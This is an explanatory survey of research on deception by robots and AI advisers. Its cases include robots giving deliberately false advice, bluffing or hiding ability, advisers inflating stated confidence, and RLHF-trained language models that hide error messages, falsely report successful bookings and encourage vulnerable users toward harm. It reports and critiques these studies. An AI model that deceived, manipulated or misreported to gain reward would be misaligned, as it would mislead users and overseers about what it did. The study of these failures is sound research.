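False advice can earn a robot more reward under a different assumption about its partner. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scans 15 sites in a town and advises its partner whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering each one. The reward penalises injuries and lost time. At a site with a threat, the penalty is 61 points if she wears the gear and 110 if she doesn't. At a site without one, it is 50 if she wears the gear and 6 if she doesn't.

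The human partner follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to her trust. Otherwise, she uses her own judgement in one version of the model (disuse) and does the opposite in the other (reverse psychology). If a reverse-psychology partner's trust is 1/3 and the robot is certain there is a threat, telling her to wear the gear means she wears it a third of the time, for an average cost of 94. If the robot tells her not to wear it, she wears it two thirds of the time, and the average cost falls to 77. The robot therefore gives a reverse-psychology partner bad advice whenever her trust is below about a half. The advice then turns out to be wrong, which lowers her trust further and makes the next piece of bad advice more effective. The robot gives a disuse partner honest advice.

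This resembles the reversed code in the scout example, since the false message usually leads to the right action. But here the person has not learned a code, and a third of the time she follows the advice and meets the threat unprotected.

No people took part, and the case for reverse psychology comes from research on how humans treat one another. Missions went worse when the robot wrongly expected reverse psychology. When initial trust was low and the robot's scans were accurate, missions with a disuse partner lost an average of 809 points if the robot expected reverse psychology, and 711 if it predicted her behavior correctly.

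### Paying the robot to earn trust

In 2021, Guo and colleagues tried to remedy the robot's dishonest advice by giving it a bonus each time its advice proved right. The bonus was worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing by the last. The robot then advised honestly at most levels of trust, except near the end of the mission. For a reverse-psychology partner with low initial trust, this honesty raised the average cost from 768 to 833. With high initial trust, the cost hardly changed (798 and 801).

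Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) showed in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* how to limit in advance the task reward a robot gives up when it is also rewarded for its partner's trust. The designer picks a function Φ of the person's trust. Whenever the state changes from *s* to *s*′, the robot receives a bonus of γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the discount factor. Over *N* rounds the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted bonuses add up to γ*ᴺ*Φ(final state) − Φ(first state). The first state is the same whatever the robot does, so the bonuses can change which policy is best only through the final level of trust. If Φ varies by no more than ε/γ*ᴺ* across the possible final states, the robot gives up at most ε of task reward.

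In a similar search mission with a reverse-psychology partner, the robot still manipulated its partner at ε = 0. It advised honestly over a wider range of trust levels at ε = 30, and over most of them at ε = 300. An allowance of 300 points is large, since whole missions in the 2021 simulations had total penalties of roughly 700 to 880 points, although the robot can lose fewer points than ε allows.

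The bonus for being trusted rewards accuracy only if people judge the robot by its results, and they may not. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people took turns with a robot dog to search for coded cubes, while the researchers varied how competent and how attentive the dog was. The researchers concluded that an attentive robot can win trust even when it is wrong. A robot rewarded for trust could therefore get its bonus without giving better advice. Guo and colleagues also describe a bonus for moving trust towards a chosen target, which would be safer if the designer set the target at the robot's true reliability.

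### Hiding ability when time is short

A short job may not give a person enough time to build trust in a robot. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, studied a person and a robot with exactly the same reward, where the person doesn't know what the robot can do. In their example, the two share control of a position on a line from 0 to 2, starting at 0.6. Finishing at 0 earns 1 point and finishing at 2 earns 2 points. In each of five moves, the person can shift the position by 0.2 and the robot by 0.1. A "capable" robot can push either way, but a "confused" one can only push left, toward 0. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

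The pair can score 2 points only if the robot is capable and both push right from the first move. The best policy for both types of robot is to push left, so the person never finds out which type she has. This policy is best only if she learns slowly. If a single push could convince her that the robot was capable, the pair could try one move to the right and turn back if the robot went left. They would then average 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points instead of 1. In wider simulations, hiding ability was the best policy more often when the job was short or the person learned slowly. In very short jobs, it was sometimes best even when the person learned perfectly.

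Sagheb and colleagues tested this with 43 people, who either shared control of a simulated car or built a block tower with a robot arm. Participants scored higher with the robot that hid its ability than with a transparent one, and liked the two about equally. However, the transparent robot received an extra reward for moves that revealed its ability, so it could earn more reward by giving up some of the task score. The result shows that revealing ability can do more harm than good in a short task, but not that people benefit from concealment itself.

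### One plate instead of two

In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), the robot's and the person's objectives only partly overlap. They set a table together in two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry in the same round. Both get 1 point for every plate on the table at the end, and each loses θ*u*² points for carrying *u* plates in a round. θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person, who doesn't know the robot's value.

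If she did, the robot would carry two plates in each round. It would get 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4 and she would get 4. Instead, the robot brings one plate in the first round and then stops. A second plate would have added 1 point and required an extra 3θ in effort, so a person who takes the robot's behaviour at face value concludes that its θ must be above 1/3. She then carries two plates herself in the second round. Three plates reach the table instead of four. The robot's return rises to 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and hers falls to 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2.

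A rational person considers that the robot may be bluffing. Bluffing gives the robot a payoff of 3 − θ instead of 4 − 8θ, which is better whenever θ, its cost of carrying, is above 1/7. So when the robot carries a single plate, she can infer only that θ lies between 1/7 and 1. If she started out thinking that every value from 0 to 1.5 was equally likely, her estimate is now 4/7, and she still carries the plates. But if she was already confident that θ was low, one plate isn't enough to convince her that it is above 1/3. The robot can't gain by bluffing her, so it carries all four plates. A trusting person with the same confident prior reaches an estimate of 0.43 and is fooled. To resist the bluff, she has to know roughly how large θ is and realise that the robot has a motive to mislead her.

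In a second simulation, misleading the person left both partners better off. The two push a table towards a goal, and the robot first pulls it the wrong way so that the person takes over. However, the simulated person began with an estimate of about 0.1 for the robot's dislike of effort, when the true value averaged 5, so some of the benefit may have come from correcting that underestimate. If the person didn't learn from the robot's actions, pulling the table away could leave the robot worse off than pushing it honestly.

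Losey and Sadigh also asked ten volunteers to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot that was rewarded for keeping it upright and for getting the person involved. When the robot unbalanced the pendulum at the start, people did more of the balancing, and the pendulum stayed upright for less time. People also agreed less that the robot was trying to keep it upright (3.45 out of 7, against 5.60 for a robot that always helped), but felt they understood both robots about equally well. The researchers suggest using this approach in rehabilitation, where patients can come to rely too much on a robot's help.

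### Whether a robot may lie for the team

Some robots explain a puzzling plan by correcting the person's understanding of the task until the plan makes sense to her. Normally every correction has to be true. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, pointed out that without this restriction the same method can produce a false explanation that is shorter or easier to follow. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that allowing false explanations gives the program many more possibilities to search, so a true explanation may take less computation to find.

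Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people to imagine searching a building after an earthquake and to judge three ways of misleading a teammate:

- falsely reporting that an area is clear, so that the teammate searches elsewhere
- blaming a detour on one blocked door, when the real reason is rubble in several other places
- blocking the teammate's route, so that they have to open a locked door that the participant needs to get through

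One group judged doing these things to a human, another judged a robot doing them to a human, and a third judged doing them to a robot. Opinion on the false report split into two camps, whoever the teammate was. People were more tolerant of the lie about the door, and about 60% approved of telling it to a robot. Their approval fell when they learned that the teammate would find out, unless the teammate was a robot. People were much more accepting of an accurate explanation that had played no part in the planning, and only 15% objected to giving it to a human.

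These answers are weak support for robots that lie. The questions stated that each deception worked, which a real robot could not be sure of, and nobody had to imagine being the person deceived. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's shorter account of the study, *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), adds that the sender of the false report could have sent a true message instead, but that the lie might be shorter. The argument for lying therefore depends on how much effort it takes to communicate, as it did for the assistant that filtered the software list. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a larger survey, in which almost 500 people rated three kinds of robot deception and accepted some more than others.

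Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the robot to a doctor who withholds bad news or prescribes a placebo. A placebo works only if the patient trusts the doctor, and that trust declines as the practice becomes known. The philosopher Sissela Bok called this "cumulative harm". Similarly, a person who has heard that the robot arm drops bottles on purpose may no longer take a dropped bottle as a reason to save the glass.

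### Trust over repeated encounters

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give a better idea of how much such methods reduce trust. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive in a simulator while an automated car tried to merge in front of them, 20 times with each of three controllers. The driver and the car compete for space, so they aren't a team with a shared reward. Median trust in a predictable, accommodating car was 5 out of 7, but drivers learned to push ahead of it. A deliberately unpredictable car was better at discouraging this, but median trust in it was only 2. The third controller became unpredictable only if fewer than 60% of its recent merges had succeeded or the driver seemed to expect it to give way. It discouraged drivers from pushing ahead about as well as the unpredictable car did, and median trust in it was 3.

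*Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) proves that below a certain level of trust, no signal from a robot, not even a true warning, can change what the person receiving it does. Even playful deception can damage trust. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), people enjoyed a robot that tricked them while handing something over, but rated it less reliable, less transparent and less safe than one that handed it over normally.

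*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes keeping trust high enough for the task instead of maximising it. The robot would measure signs of trust during the mission and adapt its behaviour, leaving value judgements to people. It can adapt without deceiving them if it can explain itself. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), Webb, Huang and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to give immediate help. Players' trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but it recovered better over the rest of the mission when the robot gave one.

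## Advice that overstates its confidence to improve joint decisions

The robots in the previous section changed how much their partner trusted them, usually over several rounds. An AI adviser can instead adjust its advice to the trust a person already has. If she tends to discount its stated confidence, it can overstate that confidence so that she gives the advice about the right weight.

Many AI systems attach a confidence to their advice, such as "80% sure". Engineers normally try to calibrate this number so that it matches how often the AI is right. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou questioned that aim in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). They adjusted an AI adviser's stated confidence to get the best final answers from the people using it, and the resulting adviser overstated its certainty.

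### Why exaggeration can help

Suppose a person has to choose between options A and B, which are equally likely to be right before she sees any evidence. Her own evidence gives A a 30% chance, and the AI's independent evidence gives it an 80% chance. To combine the two correctly, she should multiply the odds, or equivalently add their logarithms (the log-odds). Her odds are 3:7 and the AI's are 4:1, so the combined odds are 12:7, which gives A a 63% chance and means she should choose it.

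If she gives the advice half weight in log-odds, she multiplies her odds by √4 = 2 instead of 4. That gives 6:7, or 46%, so she wrongly chooses B. If the AI instead says 94%, or odds of 16:1, she multiplies by √16 = 4 and arrives at 63%.

| The AI says | She counts advice at half weight | She trusts it fully |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46% | 63% |
| 94% | 63% | 87% |

The exaggeration pushes a fully trusting person to 87% confidence in A. She still chooses A, but is far too sure of it. If her own evidence gave A only 15%, the correct combined figure would be 41%, but the exaggerated advice would take her to 74%, and she would wrongly choose A.

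Whether the number misleads depends on how the listener interprets it, as with the reversed code in the scout example. The half-weight listener acts as though the AI's evidence were worth 80%, its actual strength, so she has no false belief about it under Ward and colleagues' functional definition. The fully trusting listener acts as though it were worth 94%, and so does have a false belief.

### Fitting the advice to its users

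Vodrahalli and colleagues used four tasks, each with 32 two-option questions. People had to identify the period of a painting, the US city in a photograph, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or whether someone with a given census profile had a high income. They marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their mark. The advice attributed to an AI was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

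| Task | Participants | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after advice | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 68 | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 79 | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 49 | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Census | 50 | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

These 246 people gave 7,871 answers, and they moved their mark about half the time after receiving advice. The researchers fitted two small neural networks to this data, one to predict whether a person will move their mark and the other to predict how far.

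They then optimised the displayed confidence without changing the recommendation itself. If *L* is the log-odds of the AI's original confidence in its recommendation, the display shows log-odds of α*L* + β. The parameter α stretches the confidence and β sets a minimum, so the example above corresponds to α = 2 and β = 0. The researchers chose the α and β that gave the lowest predicted error in people's final answers. The adviser and the participants shared a goal, because the adviser gained nothing from a person's mistakes and the participants earned more for confident correct answers. The best β was large, so even hesitant advice looked fairly confident.

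The researchers tested the altered display on 50 new US participants per task, randomly showing each person either the original or the altered confidence. Their simulation had predicted a gain of 1.9 percentage points in final accuracy, and accuracy did rise in nearly all the tasks. When they repeated the test with 50 people from the UK on each of two tasks, the altered confidence raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities, or 5.2 overall. The gain across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

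Much of the benefit probably came from getting people to follow an adviser that knew more than they did. The gains were larger in the two tasks where the advice was most accurate. A further test with 100 people judging paintings compared the optimised display with one that showed the same high confidence every time, which couldn't help people decide which advice to doubt. After adjustment for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 28.5 points with the optimised display and 29.1 with the constant one, compared with 19.0 with the original confidence. Someone who always copied the advice would have scored 90%, more than any of these groups.

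The participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users, and say they aren't proposing the method for practical use.

### An overconfident adviser that made decisions worse

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that overstated confidence did harm. Its 126 participants judged which of three US cities a photograph showed, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Everyone practised on ten photographs without feedback and then judged 30 more.

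People with the overconfident AI trusted it about as much as the other groups trusted theirs, and only 26% noticed that it was overconfident. They also adopted its advice more often, including when it was wrong. A second experiment, with another 126 people, added feedback during practice and a warning about the AI's confidence.

| | Calibrated, no warning | Overconfident, no warning | Overconfident, with warning and feedback |
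|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of advice | 57% | 70% | 46% |
| Misuse rate (relying on wrong advice) | 28% | 41% | 32% |
| Disuse rate (rejecting correct advice) | 73% | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy gained from advice, in points | 11.9 | 7.2 | 8.0 |

Understating confidence did harm too, since people with the underconfident AI gained only 6.5 points.

The two studies are compatible. Both found that overstated confidence makes people rely more on advice, which helps when the advice is much better than their own judgement. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' city task, the advice was right 87% of the time and unaided people were right 71% of the time. In Li and colleagues' version, the figures were 70% and 65%, so people had much less to gain by deferring. Li and colleagues also shifted the average confidence by a fixed ten points, rather than fitting the change to how people used the advice.

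### What happens when people find out

In the worked example, the exaggeration stops working once the listener knows about it. If the half-weight listener learns that the AI doubles its log-odds, she can halve them before applying her usual discount. A report of 94% then brings her estimate only to 46%, and the AI would have to claim 99.6% to get her back to 63%. A fully trusting listener who makes the same correction reaches the right answer. Neither listener loses information, because each displayed number corresponds to a single original one, whereas deleting entries from a software list does remove information.

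People can learn this kind of correction from experience. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, with feedback after each of 50 rounds. The AI was right half the time. Participants with an overconfident AI judged 55% of its answers correctly in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. By then they were doing as well as people whose AI had not inflated its confidence (86%). The researchers modelled each person's reading of the AI as

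log-odds that the AI is right = *b* + *w* × (log-odds that the AI states),

where *b* is baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to the stated confidence, and both change after each error. A half-weight reader has *b* = 0 and *w* = 0.5.

The task made learning easier than usual. Participants were asked which colour of dot was more numerous, but the numbers were equal, so they had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice. They also found out straight away whether the AI was right, which a doctor or a loan officer may not learn for years.

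Li and colleagues' second experiment suggests that people may overcorrect if they have less practice. With the warning and feedback, 74% recognised the overconfidence. But they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its correct advice. They gained 8.0 points, which was not significantly more than people gained without the warning. People who were told that their AI was calibrated gained 12.5, so an adviser caught exaggerating can be less useful than one that was honest from the start.

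Some related evidence comes from a study of language models that were trying to persuade people rather than improve a joint decision. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that emphatic words such as "definitely" contributed to the persuasive advantage of Anthropic's Claude. Over successive questions, people complied less with deceptive models, while their compliance with truthful ones stayed stable.

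*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own ability moves towards the AI's stated confidence. If someone is overconfident, but less so than the AI, this shift makes them more overconfident.

Understating confidence may even be better for teaching. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous, before and after practising with a neural network that was 94% accurate. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. A second group saw calibrated probabilities, which were more extreme, and a third saw only its classifications, without probabilities. When people later worked without the AI, only the first group had become better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from 0.063 to 0.041 (0 is perfect). Accuracy improved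 by a similar amount in all three groups. An AI adviser optimised for the immediate decision might therefore exaggerate its confidence when the person would learn more if it understated it.

### Later work and language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the general method of fitting a model of people and then adjusting what they see, but offer less support for overstating confidence.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the original finding. The researchers distorted calibrated probabilities to offset people's known tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Their formula turns 80% into about 94%, the same exaggeration as in the worked example. They tested it on rain forecasts with 150 people and on loan approvals with 175, divided among five versions of the display. People's decisions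 followed the distorted predictions more closely than the calibrated ones, although they reported no more trust in them. However, closer agreement between decisions and predictions, the main measure, doesn't show that the decisions were better.

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a language model in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. People had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a short post, using the model's hints about what to look for. The researchers trained a simulator on 21,263 human decisions, then rewarded the model for hints that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right answer. In a test with 1,277 people, accuracy was 63.8% with these hints, 55.2% with the best alternative and 50.2% with no hints. The gain was similar in a second task, identifying a US politician's party from a speech.

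The model did not state its confidence, so this result is about which evidence it presented. Hints from the other methods mostly pointed to signs of human writing, even when an AI had written the post. After the new training, 81% of the hints for AI-written posts pointed towards AI. The same phrase, "pumped but pretty nervous too", can be described as informal emotion, which readers tend to associate with people, or as neatly balanced contrast, which they tend to associate with AI. The hints therefore imply a verdict, but readers don't recognize it as one. Shu and colleagues left out an explicit verdict so that people wouldn't simply adopt it. But a version of the same model trained to give its own verdict was right 85.6% of the time, so people might have done better with an explicit recommendation.

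The simulator had also predicted 71.2% accuracy for the new hints, well above the actual figure, but it didn't overestimate accuracy for any of the other trained versions. The model may have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes as well as to help people.

Explanations can improve decisions even when they are invented. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) studied displays that show how much each feature of a case contributed to an AI's recommendation. The researchers started with random scores and adjusted them until a model of human behaviour predicted the decision they wanted. The scores had to support the AI's recommendation overall, but they didn't have to reflect its reasons. Scores designed to promote accurate decisions raised accuracy significantly in three of four tasks, while scores designed to promote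 discriminatory ones made people's decisions less fair. In either case, people rated the invented explanations as no less transparent or useful than genuine ones. In the version meant to improve accuracy, the researchers had already computed a better answer by combining human and AI judgements, and could have shown people that instead.

None of these studies trained a language model to exaggerate its confidence for the good of a joint decision. Whether such training would produce exaggeration depends on the listener it assumes. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) counts a text as calibrated if it leads its reader to calibrated forecasts. By that test, "94%" could be better calibrated than "80%" for the half-weight listener. *LACIE* (2024) trains a model against a simulated listener who accepts any answer that sounds confident, so exaggeration leads to errors.

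A designer can also restrict what the model may send. *ComplLLM* (2026) rewards a language model for information that improves a decision, but only if its evidence supports that information. A similar rule for confidence would prevent the adviser in the worked example from claiming 94%. The adviser could still tell the person that her 30% and its 80% combine to 63%.

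## Language models that learn to mislead the people who rate them

The researchers in the previous section could score an adviser on whether people reached the right answer. Developers have no answer key for most chatbot requests, so they rely on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a language model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

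*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as an assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. The model and the human would have identical interests if the model received her true reward, but its reward comes from her ratings, which depend on what she believes happened. The model can therefore get more reward either by doing the job better or by making her think it did.

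### Rewarding what the rater believes

Analyses of RLHF usually assume that the rater sees everything that happened and chooses between two sequences of events by the Boltzmann rule from the manual example. The larger the difference in value between the sequences, the more reliably she prefers the better one. With enough comparisons, a developer can work out the difference in value between any two sequences, and so find the best policy.

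Lang and colleagues change one assumption. Their rater sees only traces of what happened, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the events behind them. She then compares the values she expects under that belief. A developer who assumes that she saw everything will recover the value events appear to have, which may differ from their true value. For any policy,

apparent score = true score + average overestimate − average underestimate.

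If RLHF prefers some policy to the truly best one, that policy has a higher apparent score but a lower true score. The rater must therefore overestimate it more than the best policy or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the model gives up real value to make its work more visible. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole supervision meeting on the details of last week's work and leaves no time to plan next week's. Their Theorem 4.5 states that deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must occur, provided that the same events always produce the same observations.

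### A hidden error message

In the main example, an assistant earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers. It can then try to install CUDA, which adds 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. It can also suppress the error messages, but hiding a failure loses a further *r* points because the rater dislikes it. The rater sees only the log. If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant either stopped there or hid a failed installation. The rater assigns probability *q* to the hidden failure.

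With a 50% chance of success, *r* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the average scores are:

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True score | Apparent score |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

An open failure has a total value of −4, and the rater scores it −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, so she scores it (1 − 5)/2 = −2. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. Under the true reward, it would do better to log them, as in the earlier CUDA example.

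In general, the rater values the short log at 1 − *q*(5 + *r*), so hiding a failure raises the rating whenever *q* is below 5/(5 + *r*). With *r* = 1, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that the log hides a failure to remove the incentive. When Lang and colleagues trained simple policies on simulated ratings, the policies switched between hiding failures and leaving them visible at exactly this threshold.

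Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of working and *q* is 0.9. Stopping is the best choice, worth 1 point, but it looks worth −4.4 to the rater. Trying openly is worth −2.5 and is rated accurately, so RLHF trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding one.

The gap between apparent and true scores would disappear if the rater knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, because she could then calculate its average score without looking at the log. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic.

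### Raters with three minutes per question

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this problem with human raters. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters each.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own.

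Thirty-five experienced readers and ten engineering and computer science students then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. Each task used 250 questions.

| | Answers, task-specific reward | Answers, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
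| Raters' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. Raters kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on answers from before and after training and writing slightly more tests for the later programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

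Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence fitted the answer. The model's programs also became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first test.

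These results show that the models misled people, but they don't establish deception, because a model may have believed its own wrong answer. A probe of the models' internal activity did little better than chance, although the same kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model with planted sabotage.

### A challenge to the question-answering result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in this work's code while trying to build on it, and describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training code cut them to a few hundred. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the cut versions no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage. When the cut version lacks the needed information, the model can't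 find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, so the model can improve its reward only by arguing better.

The researchers repaired the version that used the general reward model. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer base model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they put the missing-text problems back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

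The first author of the original paper replied that limited information was part of the design, since real raters also see only part of the material. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper never mentions this, and that a developer would treat it as a bug. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense, unreadable code.

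Wen and colleagues' raters did have the full passages, so their mistakes still show that these models had become more persuasive when wrong. But the challenge undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models. The repaired experiment suggests that if a model can find the right answer and its reward model can check it, training may favour correct answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and add that it has already done so in commercial systems that learned from users' feedback.

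### Targeting the users who can be manipulated

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but it can learn a lot about a user who gives feedback, because the user is part of the conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns to do with that information. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

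In one setting, a user asks the model to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that only the model can see. Users tend to give a poor rating when the model reports the error. After training, the model often said that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. This resembles the earlier case of the hidden error message, but here the model also makes a false statement, which the error in its own context contradicts.

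Another setting imitated therapy conversations with users who wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Most users were independent and rewarded sound advice. The rest, described as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

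A developer could easily miss such behaviour. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). When Williams and colleagues let the model write private reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Other language models simulated the users, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected problems, so the experiment can't show how common such users are or how real people would rate a real chatbot. The results show that a model can learn to treat a small group of users differently if that group rewards it for doing so. Harmful behaviour also emerged when the researchers trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

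### Claims that no longer follow the model's beliefs

Researchers later asked whether models trained in this way can still tell what is true. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants built on Llama models. A larger language model played a customer who wanted a feature, such as 8K resolution, and could see the prices of three products but not their specifications. The assistant could see the specifications, though some might be missing. The customer rated the assistant at the end of the conversation.

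In a second paper, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined what these assistants claimed about the cheapest product:

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To measure belief, Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to "true". They then calculated 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between that belief and what the model claimed. The result is near 0 if claims follow beliefs (or consistently reverse them) and near 1 if the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training. They conclude that training mainly stopped the model from reporting what it believed and did less to confuse it about the products. This is closer to deception than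 anything in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Some of the harm came from true but selective statements. For example, an assistant might praise a product's strengths and leave out the feature it lacked. The loss to customers associated with these statements grew from 0.49 to 0.89 points, on a scale where the best purchase scores 1 and an unsuitable one scores −1.

The shop setting made this behaviour more likely because customers rated the assistant before they could discover a false claim. On 2,400 other advice scenarios, the four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked each rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points, compared with 27 to 58 in the shop. The second paper reused models from the first, so it isn't an independent replication.

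### Letting raters see more

Lang and colleagues' analysis suggests the remedy of showing raters everything the model did. The repaired question-answering experiment is the best evidence that this helps. The repair let the reward model check answers against the story, but it also gave the language model the full story, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Access also isn't enough if raters don't have time to use it. Wen and colleagues' human raters had three minutes with a passage of several thousand words, far more than most people can read in that time.

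If raters can't see everything, a developer can try to correct for what they missed. Lang and colleagues did this by including the rater's beliefs in the reward-learning step. They tested the method on four toy cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong policy, and it found the right policy in three, one of them by luck. It failed in the hidden-error example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The developer can't tell from the rater's ratings how much she values each of those outcomes, so the learned reward may still favour suppression. The method also requires the developer to know what raters believe when they see each log, although small mistakes about this do little harm when the ratings contain enough information to determine the reward.

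Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a second judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, whatever the user had thought of them. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the judge was worse at spotting. Mixing in standard safety data helped less. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, the model kept most of its harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, while its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

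### Waiting for the outcome

Raters can also judge a conversation after they learn how things turned out. In the *RLHS* experiments, Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate what happened after the customer's decision, including whether the product met her requirement, before they collected the rating. False claims then no longer raise the rating, because an assistant that makes her expect too much of a television can't change the television's resolution.

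The researchers compared the two kinds of training in a study with 200 people, who chose products with the help of one assistant or the other:

| | Rated at once in training | Rated after the simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

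People rated the two assistants almost equally until they found out what they had bought. A developer who collected ratings only at the end of the chat would have seen no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

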